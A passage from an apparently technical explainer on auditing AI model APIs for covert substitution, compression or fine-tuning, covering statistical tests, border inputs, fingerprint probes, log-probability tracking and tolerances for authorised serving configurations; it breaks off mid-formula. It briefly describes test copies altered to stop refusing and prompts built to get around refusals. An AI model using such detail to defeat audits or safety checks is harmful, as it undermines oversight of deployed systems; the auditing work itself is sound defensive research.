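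Suppose the record allows a total variation distance of up to 0.025 and the examiner wants to detect distances of 0.05 or more. In the doubled units, $\varepsilon_1 = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.1$. For one Llama 3 token, the formula gives about 310,000 samples, nearly nine times as many as with no tolerance.

The number of probes needed rises because a test can no longer reject a model at every sign of a difference. A count of coincidences depends on the sum of the squared differences in probability. Moving 0.025 of probability from one token to another is within the tolerance and gives a sum of 0.00125. A forbidden difference of 0.1 spread evenly over the whole vocabulary gives about 0.00000008. By this measure, the permitted change is about 16,000 times larger than the forbidden one, so the examiner needs a test that can tell concentrated differences from widespread ones.

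Canonne and colleagues show that a test can accept distances up to the smaller of $1/\sqrt{k}$ and $\varepsilon_2/k^{1/4}$ while increasing the number of samples by at most a constant factor. For this vocabulary, that limit is a total variation distance of only 0.0014, well below the 0.034 produced by the small quantization shift in the earlier example.

### Whole answers

These figures are for a single token. With 50 tokens per answer, there are $128{,}256^{50}$, or about $10^{255}$, possible answers. The square root of that number is about $10^{128}$, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ even identity testing would need about $10^{130}$ samples in the worst case.

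Long answers are hardly ever identical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, point out that a small sample may contain no exact matches for a test to count. A usable test has to use some structure in the answers, so that two different answers can still provide evidence.

One way is to count partial matches. Gao and colleagues compare two answers token by token and count the positions that match. "The bank is based in London" and "The bank was based in London" are different answers, but they match in five of six words. The test then checks whether answers from the same system resemble each other more than answers from different systems do. With this measure, Gao and colleagues could often detect compressed or watermarked models from about ten samples per prompt.

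The position-by-position test achieves this saving but misses some differences between systems. Suppose one system answers AA or BB with equal probability, and the other answers AB or BA with equal probability. At each position, both write A half the time and B half the time, so the test detects no difference, even though the two systems never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accept that their measure cannot distinguish all distributions, but argue that it suits the changes providers are likely to make.

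Another kind of structure comes from the way a language model writes, one token at a time. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, assume that the examiner can submit any beginning of an answer and ask for the next token. Let $L$ be the length of the answers and $K$ the largest number of tokens that can come next at any point. Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in the total variation distance itself, without doubling. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Price and colleagues can estimate the distance between two systems with about

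$$\frac{L^2K}{\varepsilon^2}$$

requests to each. If the serving software keeps only about 20 tokens at each step, 50-token answers and an error of 0.05 require about 20 million requests. This is expensive, but it is a number that a well-funded examiner could reach. Price and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than about $LK/\varepsilon^2$, so at most a factor of about 50 remains to be saved here.

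Log-probabilities reduce the cost to about $L/\varepsilon^2$. The method uses the identity

$$d(P_A,P_S) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_A}\left[\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{P_S(x)}{P_A(x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over answers $x$ that the approved model generates. For each answer, the examiner multiplies the token probabilities to find how likely the whole answer is under each system. If the served system makes it 80% as likely as the approved model does, the answer scores 0.2. If the served system makes it equally likely or more likely, it scores 0. The average score estimates the distance. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, 738 answers are enough, however long they are. Generating a 50-token answer and scoring it under both systems takes about 150 requests, so the total is about 110,000.

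This method estimates the distance instead of testing for equality, so the examiner can compare the result with any tolerance in the approval record. A tolerance is likely to matter for long answers. Price and colleagues ran the same small model on two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, and measured a distance of 0.586 between their 500-token answers to one prompt. A test for exact equality would eventually flag one of those programs, although both used identical weights.

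The method needs more access than many services give. The examiner must be able to supply the beginning of the answer as well as the question, and to obtain a log-probability for every token in the scored text, including unlikely ones. Testing would take even fewer samples if the examiner could also restrict the system to any chosen set of answers and sample from within it. *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy* (2025) reviews results showing that the number of samples for identity testing would then depend only on $\varepsilon$. A language model service has no natural way to offer this access, since it can continue a given text but cannot draw from an arbitrary list of complete answers.

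Chauvin and colleagues also criticize the general formulas for taking the prompt as given. An examiner can choose prompts on which even a small change in the model has a large effect on the answer. This increases the distance to be detected, and doubling that distance cuts the $1/\varepsilon^2$ part of the probe count to a quarter.

### Probes needed for each claim

The distances below are total variation distances. Figures marked "order of" leave out constant factors.

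| Question | Main assumption | Number of probes | Claim after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the systems differ on 1% of prompts or more? | Random prompts from the relevant distribution; every difference is visible | 299 | With 95% confidence, they differ on less than 1% of such prompts |
| Do they differ on one prompt in a million or more? | The same | About 3 million | The same, for one in a million |
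| Does the provider substitute another model for 1% of requests or more? | Random substitution; every substitute answer is recognisable | 299 | With 95% confidence, the substitution rate is below 1% |
| The same | A classifier catches 80% of substitute answers and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones | About 1,200 | A 1% substitution rate would have failed 80% of the time |
| Is the served system one of 1,000 suspects? | Deterministic outputs; access to every suspect | At most 1,000 | It is none of the suspects |
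| The same | Random outputs; Chernoff information of at least 0.05 per probe | About 200 | It is very unlikely to be any of the suspects |
| Is one next-token distribution at least 0.05 away from the approved one? | 128,256 tokens; known reference | Order of 36,000 | For this prompt, a difference of 0.05 is unlikely |
| The same | Reference sample only | Order of 55,000 from each system | The same |
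| The same, allowing differences up to 0.025 | Known reference | Order of 310,000 | The same, and the test also accepts permitted changes |
| Are 50-token answers at least 0.05 away? | Known reference; no structure | Order of $10^{130}$ | None in practice |
| How far apart are the 50-token answers? | Log-probabilities for any text | 738 answers, about 110,000 requests | With 95% confidence, the estimate is within 0.05 of the true distance for this prompt |

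## Choosing which probes to send

The best probes for distinguishing a changed model from the approved one depend on what the service returns. Every service returns text, but only some also return log-probabilities. Some text-based tests also require a copy of the approved model's weights.

### Asking the model its name

Asking a model what it is gives poor evidence of its identity. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked four open-weight models and their compressed copies identity questions, 500 times each. The replies gave only a family name, such as "Gemma", or a developer, such as "Google DeepMind". Direct questions about size or compression got a correct answer less than 5% of the time.

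A provider can also change a model's answer about its identity by adding one line of text. When the researchers added a system prompt telling three other companies' models that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, the models identified themselves correctly much less often. This happens because a model cannot look up its own file name, so it repeats what its training data or system prompt contained.

Two other simple checks also fail to distinguish compressed models reliably. Benchmark scores may barely change with compression. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. Comparing answers word for word at temperature 0 flags every service, whether or not its model is compressed. Over 100 questions, Cai and colleagues never got an exact match between commercial services and their own copies of the same models.

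### Text from ordinary prompts

The kernel test of Gao and colleagues needs only text and a reference sample. The examiner collects several answers to each prompt from both systems. The count of matching positions described earlier is known as the Hamming kernel. For two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, it is

$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y'_i]$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares the agreement within each system with the agreement between them:

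$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P_A}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P_S}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_A,\,y'\sim P_S}[k(y,y')]$$

Suppose two answers from the approved model match in 20 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service match in 22, and an answer from the approved model matches one from the service in 17. The MMD is $20 + 22 - 2 \times 17 = 8$. If the systems were identical, all three averages would be equal and the MMD would be zero. To learn how large an MMD chance alone can produce, the examiner can pool the answers, shuffle them into two new groups and recalculate the MMD, repeating the process about a thousand times.

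Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each an instruction to continue a Wikipedia passage in one of five languages. For each prompt, they collected 10 answers of up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. Against compressed and watermarked versions of five models, the test's median power was 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as coming from one provider.) The test was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It had a better than even chance of detecting fine-tuning after 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the prompts were from Wikipedia.

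Gao and colleagues compared characters rather than tokens when testing for whole-model swaps, because different models may divide text into different tokens. Their test had 100% power to detect swaps among 13 models, except within the Llama family. There the power was 75% between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and 76% between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. One audit cost less than a dollar.

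The median of 77.4% combines easy and hard cases. Cai and colleagues ran the kernel test against 8-bit copies of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and its power stayed below 20%. Its power was higher on two 70-billion-parameter models, but fell to about the false-alarm rate when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit copy.

An examiner who also has the approved weights can learn more from each answer. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the service once and to their own copy of the model 100 times. They rank each token in an answer by its probability under the approved model, with rank 1 for the most likely token at that position, and score the answer by the average logarithm of these ranks.

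The service's answer then gets a position $r$ among the 100 local answers. If 70 of them have lower scores, $r$ is 0.70, and a random draw settles any ties. When the two systems match, these positions spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are:

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - \frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Here $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest of the $n$ positions, one for each prompt.

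Zhu and colleagues ran the rank test and the kernel test on 100 requests each, with answers of up to 30 tokens, and averaged each test's power over every substitution rate from 0 to 100%.

| Change to the model | Rank test | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copies of three models | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| 8-bit copies of the same models | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Hidden system prompts that remove safety limits | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

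Because the false-alarm rate was 5%, an average power of 0.05 is no better than chance, so both tests missed most 8-bit compression. The rank test has an advantage partly because it uses prompts from real conversations and sends each one only once, which makes it hard for a provider to detect an audit.

The newest test of this kind, *API-TAIL* (2026), also scores one answer per prompt with the approved weights, but counts the answers that are extremely improbable for the approved model. This suits partial substitution, where most answers are genuine. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, its power against a 10% substitution rate was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 cases. Its power was zero in one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In the same study, the kernel and rank tests had no power once the researchers had adjusted them to tolerate legitimate settings,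 a problem covered in the next section.

### Border inputs

An examiner can search for prompts that reveal even a tiny change to the model, instead of sending ordinary prompts and analysing the answers more cleverly. Border inputs, which are prompts on which two or more next tokens are nearly tied, can serve this purpose. Chauvin and colleagues proved that they become extremely sensitive to such changes when the temperature is close to zero.

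Suppose two tokens have equal scores, and an update raises one score by 0.01. At temperature 1, the probability of that token rises from 50% to 50.25%, and the examiner would need about 310,000 answers to detect the change with the usual error rates. At temperature 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, and a few answers are enough. If the scores had started one point apart, the service would give the same token before and after the update at this temperature, and no number of answers would reveal the change.

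The theorem expresses this with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which measures how much evidence one answer carries about a small change in the weights. With only two plausible tokens, it reduces to

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{g^2\,p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first token, $T$ is the temperature and $g$ is how quickly the gap between the two scores changes as the weights change. For a tie, $p$ stays at one half as $T$ falls, so the ratio grows without limit. Without a tie, $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $T^2$, so the ratio goes to zero. In general, if $k$ tokens share the highest score,

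$$\lim_{T\to 0}\text{SNR}^2 = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } k = 1 \\ \infty & \text{if } k \ge 2 \end{cases}$$

Chauvin and colleagues call this jump a phase transition. The second case holds for almost every direction in which the weights could change, except those that leave the tie intact.

Exact ties between scores are fairly common in practice, even though they should almost never occur between real numbers. This is because computers round the scores and small fluctuations on the server push the result one way or the other. To find ties, Chauvin and colleagues send single-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep any prompt that gets more than one answer. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, three draws will include both 75% of the time. The search took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial services.

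The examiner then records about 50 answers to each border input as the reference sample, and later sends the inputs again. In the simplest version of the test, the examiner flags the service if a token appears in one sample but not the other. This almost always catches a service that now returns only one of the two tokens. But an unchanged service with two equally likely answers has a 25% chance of giving the same answer three times in a row, so three new answers to one prompt are too few. Ten would reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.2%. Chauvin and colleagues instead send five border inputs three times each and average the total variation distance over the five.

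They measured the result on TinyChange, a benchmark from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) for comparing how well methods detect small changes. The original version contains 58 altered copies of each of five open-weight models. Some copies were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, and others had a fraction of their weights removed or random noise added to their weights. A method's score is its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

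Chauvin and colleagues tested border inputs on nine models and a wider range of changes. The method had an AUC of 0.90, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For the same money, the kernel test at temperature 0 reached an AUC of 0.61. It needed $67 a year, about 30 times as much, to reach 0.88. Border inputs still had an AUC of 0.87 after a single step of fine-tuning.

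Border inputs work much like the sequences in a characterizing set, which produce different outputs from different states of a finite-state machine. The examiner calculates each of those sequences from the machine's diagram to distinguish two known states with certainty. The examiner finds border inputs by trial and error. A border input distinguishes the approved model from nearly any close neighbour, including ones nobody has listed, but this method doesn't guarantee a complete test suite.

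Knowing that a prompt is a border input for one model barely helps predict whether it is one for another, so an examiner has to find border inputs and collect the reference answers while the service is known to be running the approved model. The method also needs the first token the model writes, which some services hide because the model reasons privately before it answers.

In 2019, researchers working on image classifiers introduced sensitive-sample fingerprinting, which uses a model's weights to compute images whose classification changes as much as possible when the weights change. Later methods for language models also computed their probes from a model's internals. An examiner who has never had the weights can use border inputs for the same purpose.

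### Questions with revealing answers

Less sensitive probes are enough to detect that a provider has swapped in a different model altogether. For example, when asked for a random number between 1 and 100, language models give some numbers much more often than others. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 most often answered 47 and Llama 3.3 most often answered 53.

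Bruckner turned these habits into a fingerprint. Ten short tasks, such as naming a random colour or flipping a coin, in four languages make 40 probes, and each answer is a single word. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two models' answers to one probe are:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\log_2\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

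The divergence between two answer distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If one model answers "heads" 90% of the time and another 50%, the divergence is about 0.15. Across 165 models, the median divergence was 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.489 between different models.

With all 40 probes, the AUC was 0.971 and the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common) was 7.3%. A smaller audit that sends 16 probes 15 times each takes 240 requests, costs a few cents at most, and has an equal error rate of 9.5%. Error rates this high don't justify accusing a provider, so an examiner would set a stricter threshold and accept more misses, or treat a flag as a reason to test further. The experiment compared models with other models, so it shows little about how well the fingerprint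 detects a lightly compressed copy. It also excluded models that always reason before answering.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, use similar probes, asking for random digits or short random strings, and work out in advance how many the audit will need. They train a classifier on answers from the approved model and likely substitutes. A small pilot then measures how quickly the error falls as the number of answers $m$ grows:

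$$\ln(\text{error}) \approx a - I m$$

The pilot gives the values of $a$ and $I$. If the error starts near 1 and halves with each answer, 10 answers bring it below 1 in 1,000. The method can also estimate the substitution rate. If the classifier flags 2% of the approved model's answers, 62% of the substitute's and 20% of the service's, the estimated rate is $(0.20 - 0.02)/(0.62 - 0.02)$, or 30%. For substitutes that were easy enough to distinguish from the claimed model, Zhang and colleagues detected a 30% substitution rate with an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%.

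Questions about moderately obscure facts can also help identify a model. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask for obscure numbers, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. Most models agree about common facts, and on the most obscure ones even a single model gives a different answer each time. For facts between these extremes, a model repeats the same answer, right or wrong, while other models often give a different one. On these questions, four models reproduced their own recorded answers 84 to 93% of the time, while other models gave the same answers 44 to 79% of the time.

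The method has three stages:

1. The approved model proposes questions, and the examiner keeps those that it answers consistently under different settings. The examiner can also discard questions that a cheap model answers in the same way.
2. The examiner asks the approved model again, counts how often it departs from its own recorded answers, and calculates a cautious upper limit for that rate.
3. The examiner sends the questions to the service, in batches of ten, and flags it if the number of departures is too large for chance to explain at that limit.

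With 300 questions and an upper limit of 4%, for example, the service fails if 19 or more answers differ.

Fang and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 commercial models and caught all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price range. They raised no false alarms in 16 trials with the correct model, or in 28 more trials with newer questions and models, but 44 trials without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 6.6%. Preparing questions for six expensive models cost $7.07 in total, and the most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost $0.67.

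A stronger substitute is harder to catch because it can reproduce many of the same facts. When the substitute was in a higher price range than the claimed model, the test caught it in 72 of 85 cases. Partial substitution is also harder to catch. With two rounds of questions, Fang and colleagues' test reached 95% power only when the substitution rate was at least 15% to 55%, depending on the pair of models.

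### Log-probabilities

A service that reports log-probabilities gives away much more with each token. In the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues send a single letter, "x", and request one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, so the test compares averages. Let $\bar a_i$ be the average log-probability of token $i$ in the reference sample, $\bar b_i$ its average in the new sample, and $m$ the number of different tokens reported. The statistic is

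$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right|$$

If a token is missing from one reply's list, the examiner gives it the lowest value on that list. Shuffling the replies between the two samples shows how large $S$ could be by chance, as in the kernel test.

With ten replies on each side, the log-probability method had an AUC of 0.915 on the original version of TinyChange, compared with 0.670 for the kernel test. It could reliably detect the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the kernel test needed half the weights to be removed. At GPT-4.1 prices, sending the prompts hourly for a year would cost $0.14 for the log-probability method and $146 for the kernel test. The kernel test does worse here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments mainly because many of TinyChange's alterations are far smaller than 4-bit compression or a watermark.

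Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts nearly all the weights, so it slightly shifts the scores for every prompt. Even the prompt "x" can therefore reveal fine-tuning on unrelated conversations. Longer prompts improved the AUC by only about 0.01.

All the methods struggled with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. After one training step, a LoRA update changed one of the models about 1/3,000 as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. A test of the first token could also miss a change that affects only how answers end, such as a setting that shortens them.

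The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Of the 710 services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, only 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also make the test more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own interface.

### Detecting a different model or any change

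Some of these methods identify a model or its family and work best when small alterations don't affect their results, while others are meant to detect any change, however small. A result from one kind can easily be mistaken for a result from the other.

Text classifiers detect some model substitutions much better than others. Cai and colleagues report that a classifier given long answers can tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models of the same series with about 80%. When they trained such classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies, accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance. Passing such a test is therefore good evidence that the deployed model is not a completely different one, but it provides no evidence about whether the model has been compressed.

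Identifying the family is also easier for some models than for others. Bruckner matched each model to the one with the most similar fingerprint and found the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Heavy further training can hide a model's origins. One model that Nvidia built from Llama 3.3 looked more like a Qwen model than like any Llama.

Border inputs and log-probability tracking belong to the second kind. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes another method of this kind, which sends 800 short requests, converts the answers into lists of numbers and checks for shifts in their distribution. These tests can detect a change but can't identify its cause, which could be a new model, a rewritten system prompt or a different chip.

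The kernel test falls between the two, because the MMD estimates how far apart the systems are. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family were usually closer to each other than models of the same size. If the approval record allows a tolerance, an examiner can use a distance like this more easily than a test that flags any change.

### A guide to choosing

| What the examiner has | Suitable probe | Size of one check | What it tends to miss |
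|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | The letter "x", one token in reply | 10 requests | LoRA fine-tuning; changes that appear only later in an answer |
| Text, control of the temperature, and access when the approval begins | Border inputs | 15 requests, after a search of up to about 1,500 | Changes in models that hide their reasoning |
| Text and the approved weights, with partial substitution suspected | Ordinary prompts, counting very improbable answers | 200 requests | Some earlier releases of the same model |
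| Text and a reference sample for a particular task | The kernel test on prompts from that task | 250 requests of up to 50 tokens | 8-bit and 16-bit compression; low substitution rates |
| Text, and a trusted source of the approved model, with a cheaper model suspected | Questions at the edge of the model's knowledge | 105 to 681 questions in the main study, ten per request | Stronger substitutes; low substitution rates |
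| The same, but very little money | One-word answers to trivial questions | 240 requests | Close relatives of the approved model |

An examiner who must monitor a service on an ongoing basis can combine two of these tests. A check with log-probabilities or border inputs takes few enough resources to run every hour, and an alarm can trigger a more resource-intensive test that shows whether the service is running a different model. The reverse order works badly, because a monthly test of model identity would let the service run a compressed model for months without raising an alarm.

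Neither kind of probe replaces requests on the subject of the audit. A new system prompt usually shifts the answer even to "x", because it changes the start of the model's input. But if a provider switches off a safety filter that acts only on dangerous requests, the answers to every harmless probe in the table can stay the same. An examiner who cares about refusals therefore has to send some requests that the approved system would refuse.

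## Allowing for legitimate changes in how a model is served

A provider can serve the approved model and still fail to reproduce the reference sample, because answers also depend on the hardware, the serving software, the default settings and any instructions that the provider adds. An examiner who compares the service with the approved model in only one configuration can mistake a change in any of these for a substitute model. Comparing the service with every authorised deployment avoids most of these false alarms but makes some substitutes harder to detect.

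### Rounding and server load

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, the sum rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the 4s together first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why the order can differ between two identical requests. The main cause is that servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the software divides up the sums differently for small and large batches to keep the whole chip busy. The size of a batch depends on how many people are using the service, so the same request to the same weights can get a different answer at a busier time of day. A common theory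 blames parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but the calculations behind a model's answer rarely depend on which processor finishes first.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the company's batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The software was slower, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang. In 50 trials of one test, the normal mode produced up to 18 different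 answers and the new mode only one.

These modes guarantee identical answers only while the hardware and software stay the same. *DiFR* (2025) points out that real services often mix several types of chip and serving software. Some models also have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. The other requests in the batch can affect which part that is.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the combinations with a common 16-bit number format, but did not vary with 32-bit calculations. Answers diverged where two tokens were almost equally likely. In one example, the model gave "know"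 a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% on another.

Border inputs rely on the same near-ties, so an examiner who uses them should first measure how much the approved model's answers vary across the permitted hardware. Log-probabilities vary for the same reasons, so the test by Chauvin and colleagues compares their averages.

### Defaults and added instructions

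Providers also make choices that can change the answers far more than rounding usually does.

| Choice | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|
| Temperature | Makes unlikely tokens more or less common |
| Truncation | Removes unlikely tokens, for instance all but the top 20 |
| Repetition and presence penalties | Lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared |
| Added system prompt | Changes the text that the model responds to |
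| Reasoning mode | Determines whether the model works through a problem before answering |

A presence penalty, for example, subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has already appeared. In the earlier example, three tokens had scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the first had a probability of 0.67. If that token has already appeared and the penalty is 1.5, its probability falls to 0.31. The total variation distance is 0.36, about ten times the 0.034 in the quantization example. *API-TAIL* found that one model's own developer applied a presence penalty of about 1.5.

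Customers may know nothing about such settings. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five serving programs and a reference program, with the same weights and prompts and a temperature of 0. The choice of program changed benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points, the gap for a model that solved 78.5% of a set of mathematics problems on the reference program and 61.9% on Ollama. Much of that gap came from two hidden defaults. Ollama applied a repetition penalty, which lowered the model's score by 11.7 points, and inserted an extra token at the start of the prompt, which lowered it by 7.4.

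The choice of serving software also made a difference of 8.9 percentage points in how often the same model complied with prompts designed to get around its refusals. A legitimate change of serving software can therefore shift the refusal rate an auditor measured.

An examiner can specify some settings in each request, but a service might not apply them. Of the 36 services that *API-TAIL* classified, six ignored the requested temperature.

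### More probes, more false alarms

If a test allows only one configuration, a larger sample makes it more likely to flag an honest provider who uses a different one, even though larger samples normally make tests more reliable.

Suppose the approved model answers "yes" to a question 50% of the time in the reference configuration and 53% of the time with an authorised system prompt. An examiner who tests for a rate of exactly 50%, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, flags the honest provider about 9% of the time with 100 requests, about 47% of the time with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000. The test correctly detects a difference that the approval allows.

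Even trivial changes in wording can have this effect. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a Llama model whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, then asked again with the name written "R.A. Fisher". The model answered "yes" 87.0% of the time to the first version and 94.8% of the time to the second. About 210 answers to each version would be enough to detect this difference with the usual error rates. A provider who tidied the punctuation in a system prompt could cause a similar shift.

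Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, measured the problem in coding agents, models that read, edit and run code for a user. They served Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations that they treated as authorised, such as with reasoning switched on or off. When they compared these honest services with only the default configuration, they wrongly flagged 68.6% of them. When they compared the same measurements with all nine configurations, they wrongly flagged 1.4%.

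They also varied the length of the audit for three models with public weights. When the audit used only the agents' behaviour and a single reference, the average false accusation rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the audit became four times as long. The rate never exceeded 3.9% when they allowed for every authorised configuration. The kernel and rank tests described earlier had the same weakness as the single-reference audit, and flagged every honest service that had switched reasoning off.

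### Why a wider tolerance fails

Lu and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, which is to keep one reference configuration and accept larger differences from it. They found that some authorised changes altered the agent's behaviour more than changes to the weights did.

They measured how far each service's behaviour was from the default, in units of its normal variation. The median distance was between 4.6 and 13.5 for three of the authorised configurations, but only between 1.7 and 3.1 for three altered copies of the model. One copy stored its weights in 4 bits, another had small edits that preserved its behaviour, and the third had been modified so that it no longer refused harmful requests.

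A tolerance wide enough to accept all the honest services therefore accepted all three altered copies. Lu and colleagues chose the tightest tolerance that still passed every authorised configuration, and it caught only 26.3% of substitutes overall. A regulator using this tolerance could approve a model because of its refusals and later pass a copy that no longer refused.

Having a separate reference for each authorised configuration avoids the need for a single wide tolerance, which could also accept altered copies of the model. Suppose the default configuration is at 0 on a scale, another authorised configuration is at 10, and an altered copy is at 3. A single tolerance around 0 has to extend to 10 to include the second configuration, so it also includes the copy. A tolerance of 1 around each authorised configuration excludes the copy.

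A list of references is useful only if the measurements are sensitive enough to tell altered models from authorised ones. In the agents' behaviour, each of the three altered copies barely differed from its nearest authorised configuration, so Lu and colleagues needed additional probes that respond more directly to the weights.

### The composite null hypothesis

The statistical form of such a list is a composite null hypothesis. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of authorised deployments, and let $P_{A,c}$ be the distribution of the approved model's answers in configuration $c$. The hypothesis is that the service's distribution $P_S$ is one of these, without saying which:

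$$H_0:\ P_S \in \{P_{A,c} : c \in \mathcal{C}\}$$

For each permitted configuration, the examiner calculates a p-value, the probability that an honest service in that configuration would differ from the reference at least as much as the tested service does. A small p-value is evidence against that configuration, so the examiner flags the service only if every p-value is 5% or less.

The examiner flags a provider only after rejecting every listed configuration, which keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% or below, however long the list is. An honest provider uses one of the listed configurations, and the comparison wrongly rejects that configuration at most 5% of the time.

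Allowing for legitimate changes lowers the test's power. In the earlier yes-or-no example, limits of 40 and 60 "yes" answers out of 100 caught a substitute with a 65% rate about 83% of the time. Suppose an authorised system prompt raises the approved model's own rate from 50% to 60%. To keep false alarms below 5% in both configurations, the examiner has to raise the upper limit from 60 to 68, and the power falls to about 23%. Restoring it to 80% would take roughly 600 requests. If the authorised prompt raised the rate to 65%, the same as the substitute's, no number of requests would help, and the examiner would need a different question.

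Lu and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. For a test with a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ in every authorised configuration, and an audit of $N$ independent answers,

$$\text{power} \le \alpha + \min_{c\in\mathcal{C}} d\left(P_S^N,\ P_{A,c}^N\right)$$

where $P_S$ is now the substitute's distribution, $P^N$ is the distribution of all $N$ answers together and $d$ is the total variation distance. The authorised configuration that most resembles the substitute sets the limit. Adding a configuration to the list can lower this limit but never raise it.

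Sampling errors further weaken the test when several configurations are allowed, because the examiner usually has to estimate each configuration's distribution from a limited reference sample. Acharyya and colleagues note that each additional reference is another chance for an estimate to be close to the service's answers by accident. With a fixed budget, each additional configuration also leaves fewer reference answers for the others.

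### API-TAIL: separating a general shift from odd answers

*API-TAIL*, from October 2026, recovers some of this power by using a difference in how honest changes and partial substitution affect the answers. A new temperature or penalty shifts all the answers together, whereas a provider who substitutes another model for one request in ten leaves most answers unchanged and adds a few that the approved model would be very unlikely to write.

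With the approved weights and one answer from the service to each prompt, the examiner takes four steps.

**Score each answer.** The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability under the approved model, so unlikely tokens have high values. At temperature $T$, let $s_t(T)$ be the surprisal of the token at position $t$, $H_t(T)$ the average that the model itself would produce there, and $\sigma_t^2(T)$ the variance. The score of an answer with $L$ tokens is

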